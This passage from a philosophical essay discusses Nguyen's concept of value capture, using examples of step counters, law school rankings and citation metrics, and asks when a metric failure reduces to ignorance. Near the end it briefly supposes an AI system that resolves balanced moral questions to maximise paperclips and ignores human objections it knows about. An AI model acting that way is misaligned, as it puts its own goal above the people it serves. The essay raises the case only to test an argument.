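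He calls this value capture. It begins with someone whose values are rich and subtle, or still forming. Their surroundings, often an institution, offer them an explicit and usually simplified version of a value, such as a score. Then, as he says in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), "the simplified version takes over." It comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life, and they don't adapt it to their own circumstances.

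Value capture requires more than using a metric or responding to incentives. Someone might use a step target but drop it after a few months if they don't feel any healthier. Nguyen cites research by Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on the law school rankings published by *US News & World Report*. Many schools gave up distinctive missions, such as serving local communities, because a lower rank meant fewer donations and applicants. Their administrators may have kept their old values and only responded to incentives, like the teacher who drills for a bonus. But most applicants seemed to care about the rankings for their own sake. The Effective Altruism Forum page *value capture* similarly distinguishes the many cases of Goodhart's law in which people only optimise a proxy from value capture, which also changes their values.

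Value capture can happen without any reward. When the United Nations published its Human Development Index, the index's own committee warned that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, governments still became intensely interested in their rank, though no concrete benefits depended on it.

### By whose standard?

Suppose a woman values an evening at the opera with friends at 5 and an evening walk at 3. After a year with a step counter, she values the opera at 1 and the walk at 4, so she goes for the walk. Her goal now matches the metric, so following the metric can't lead her away from her goal. She has chosen well by her new values, but by her old ones she has lost 2, because she gave up an evening worth 5 for one worth 3.

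Her decision to start wearing the counter is easier to judge, because she had only her old values then. If she wanted to be healthier without giving up her friends, and could have found out what the counter would do to her, then relying on it was a metric failure. It was also a causal mistake, because her causal diagram had no arrow from the metric to her own values.

However, old values aren't always the right standard. Nguyen avoided most exercise for the first two decades of his life and later came to love several sports. By his earlier values, much of the time he spent on those sports was wasted, but hardly anyone would call the change a failure. Some people have no old values to compare with, such as a law school applicant who adopts the rankings before working out what kind of lawyer to be.

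Nguyen therefore asks instead how well people's values suit their particular lives. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to climb ever harder routes and was miserable. He flourished after he switched his aim to elegant, controlled movement. Values can improve through this kind of feedback, but institutions need metrics that mean the same thing everywhere, so people can't adjust them to fit themselves. Fitbit users, for example, can't change how the device counts steps. Nguyen concludes that value capture has a drawback even for someone who adopts the metric voluntarily and with full information. He doesn't claim it is always wrong, because people also gain motivation and clarity.

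This needn't be a case of failure without ignorance. If the extra exercise is worth the loss of fit, adopting the metric was the best choice. If it isn't, and the person knew that beforehand, either they were pursuing something other than a life that suits them or they failed to act on what they knew. The reduction applies only to agents that maximise expected utility for the goal in question, so it doesn't cover weakness of will.

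Some people change their behaviour but still describe their values in the same way. Nguyen imagines an academic who still says that he cares about truth and understanding but judges his articles by their citations and the rank of the journal. The metric fails by his stated values whenever he could have foreseen that a less popular article would contribute more to understanding, but he is doing well by the values he acts on. Deciding which values to judge him by is the same problem as deciding what Maria wants.

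### Which versions of the reduction survive?

The same reduction holds for any utility function that someone has specified. If the flatmate adopts either model of Maria, full knowledge and unlimited computation are enough to work out where to put the phone.

A weaker version still holds if several utility functions are acceptable and no fact determines which is correct. An agent that knows the effects of all its actions and can compare them can always avoid choosing an action that is worse than an available alternative on every acceptable function. So if an agent trying to satisfy those functions moves the world from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0), it must lack knowledge or computation.

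Where the acceptable functions disagree, neither choice is better, so there is no metric failure for the reduction to explain. The agent's conduct can still seem wrong. Steiner imagines an AI system that settles every evenly balanced moral question in whichever way produces the most paperclips. The system may know everything, and each of its decisions may be acceptable on some model of human values, but few people would want it to decide this way. A defender of the reduction can add that objection to the goal, and the system then fails to meet the enlarged goal. But if the system knew about the objection and gave it no weight, more knowledge would not change what it does.

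If goals change, the reduction has to specify whose goal it is about and at what time. Knowing how the step counter would change her could have prevented a failure by the values the walker had when she bought it, but the change isn't a failure by the values she has a year later.
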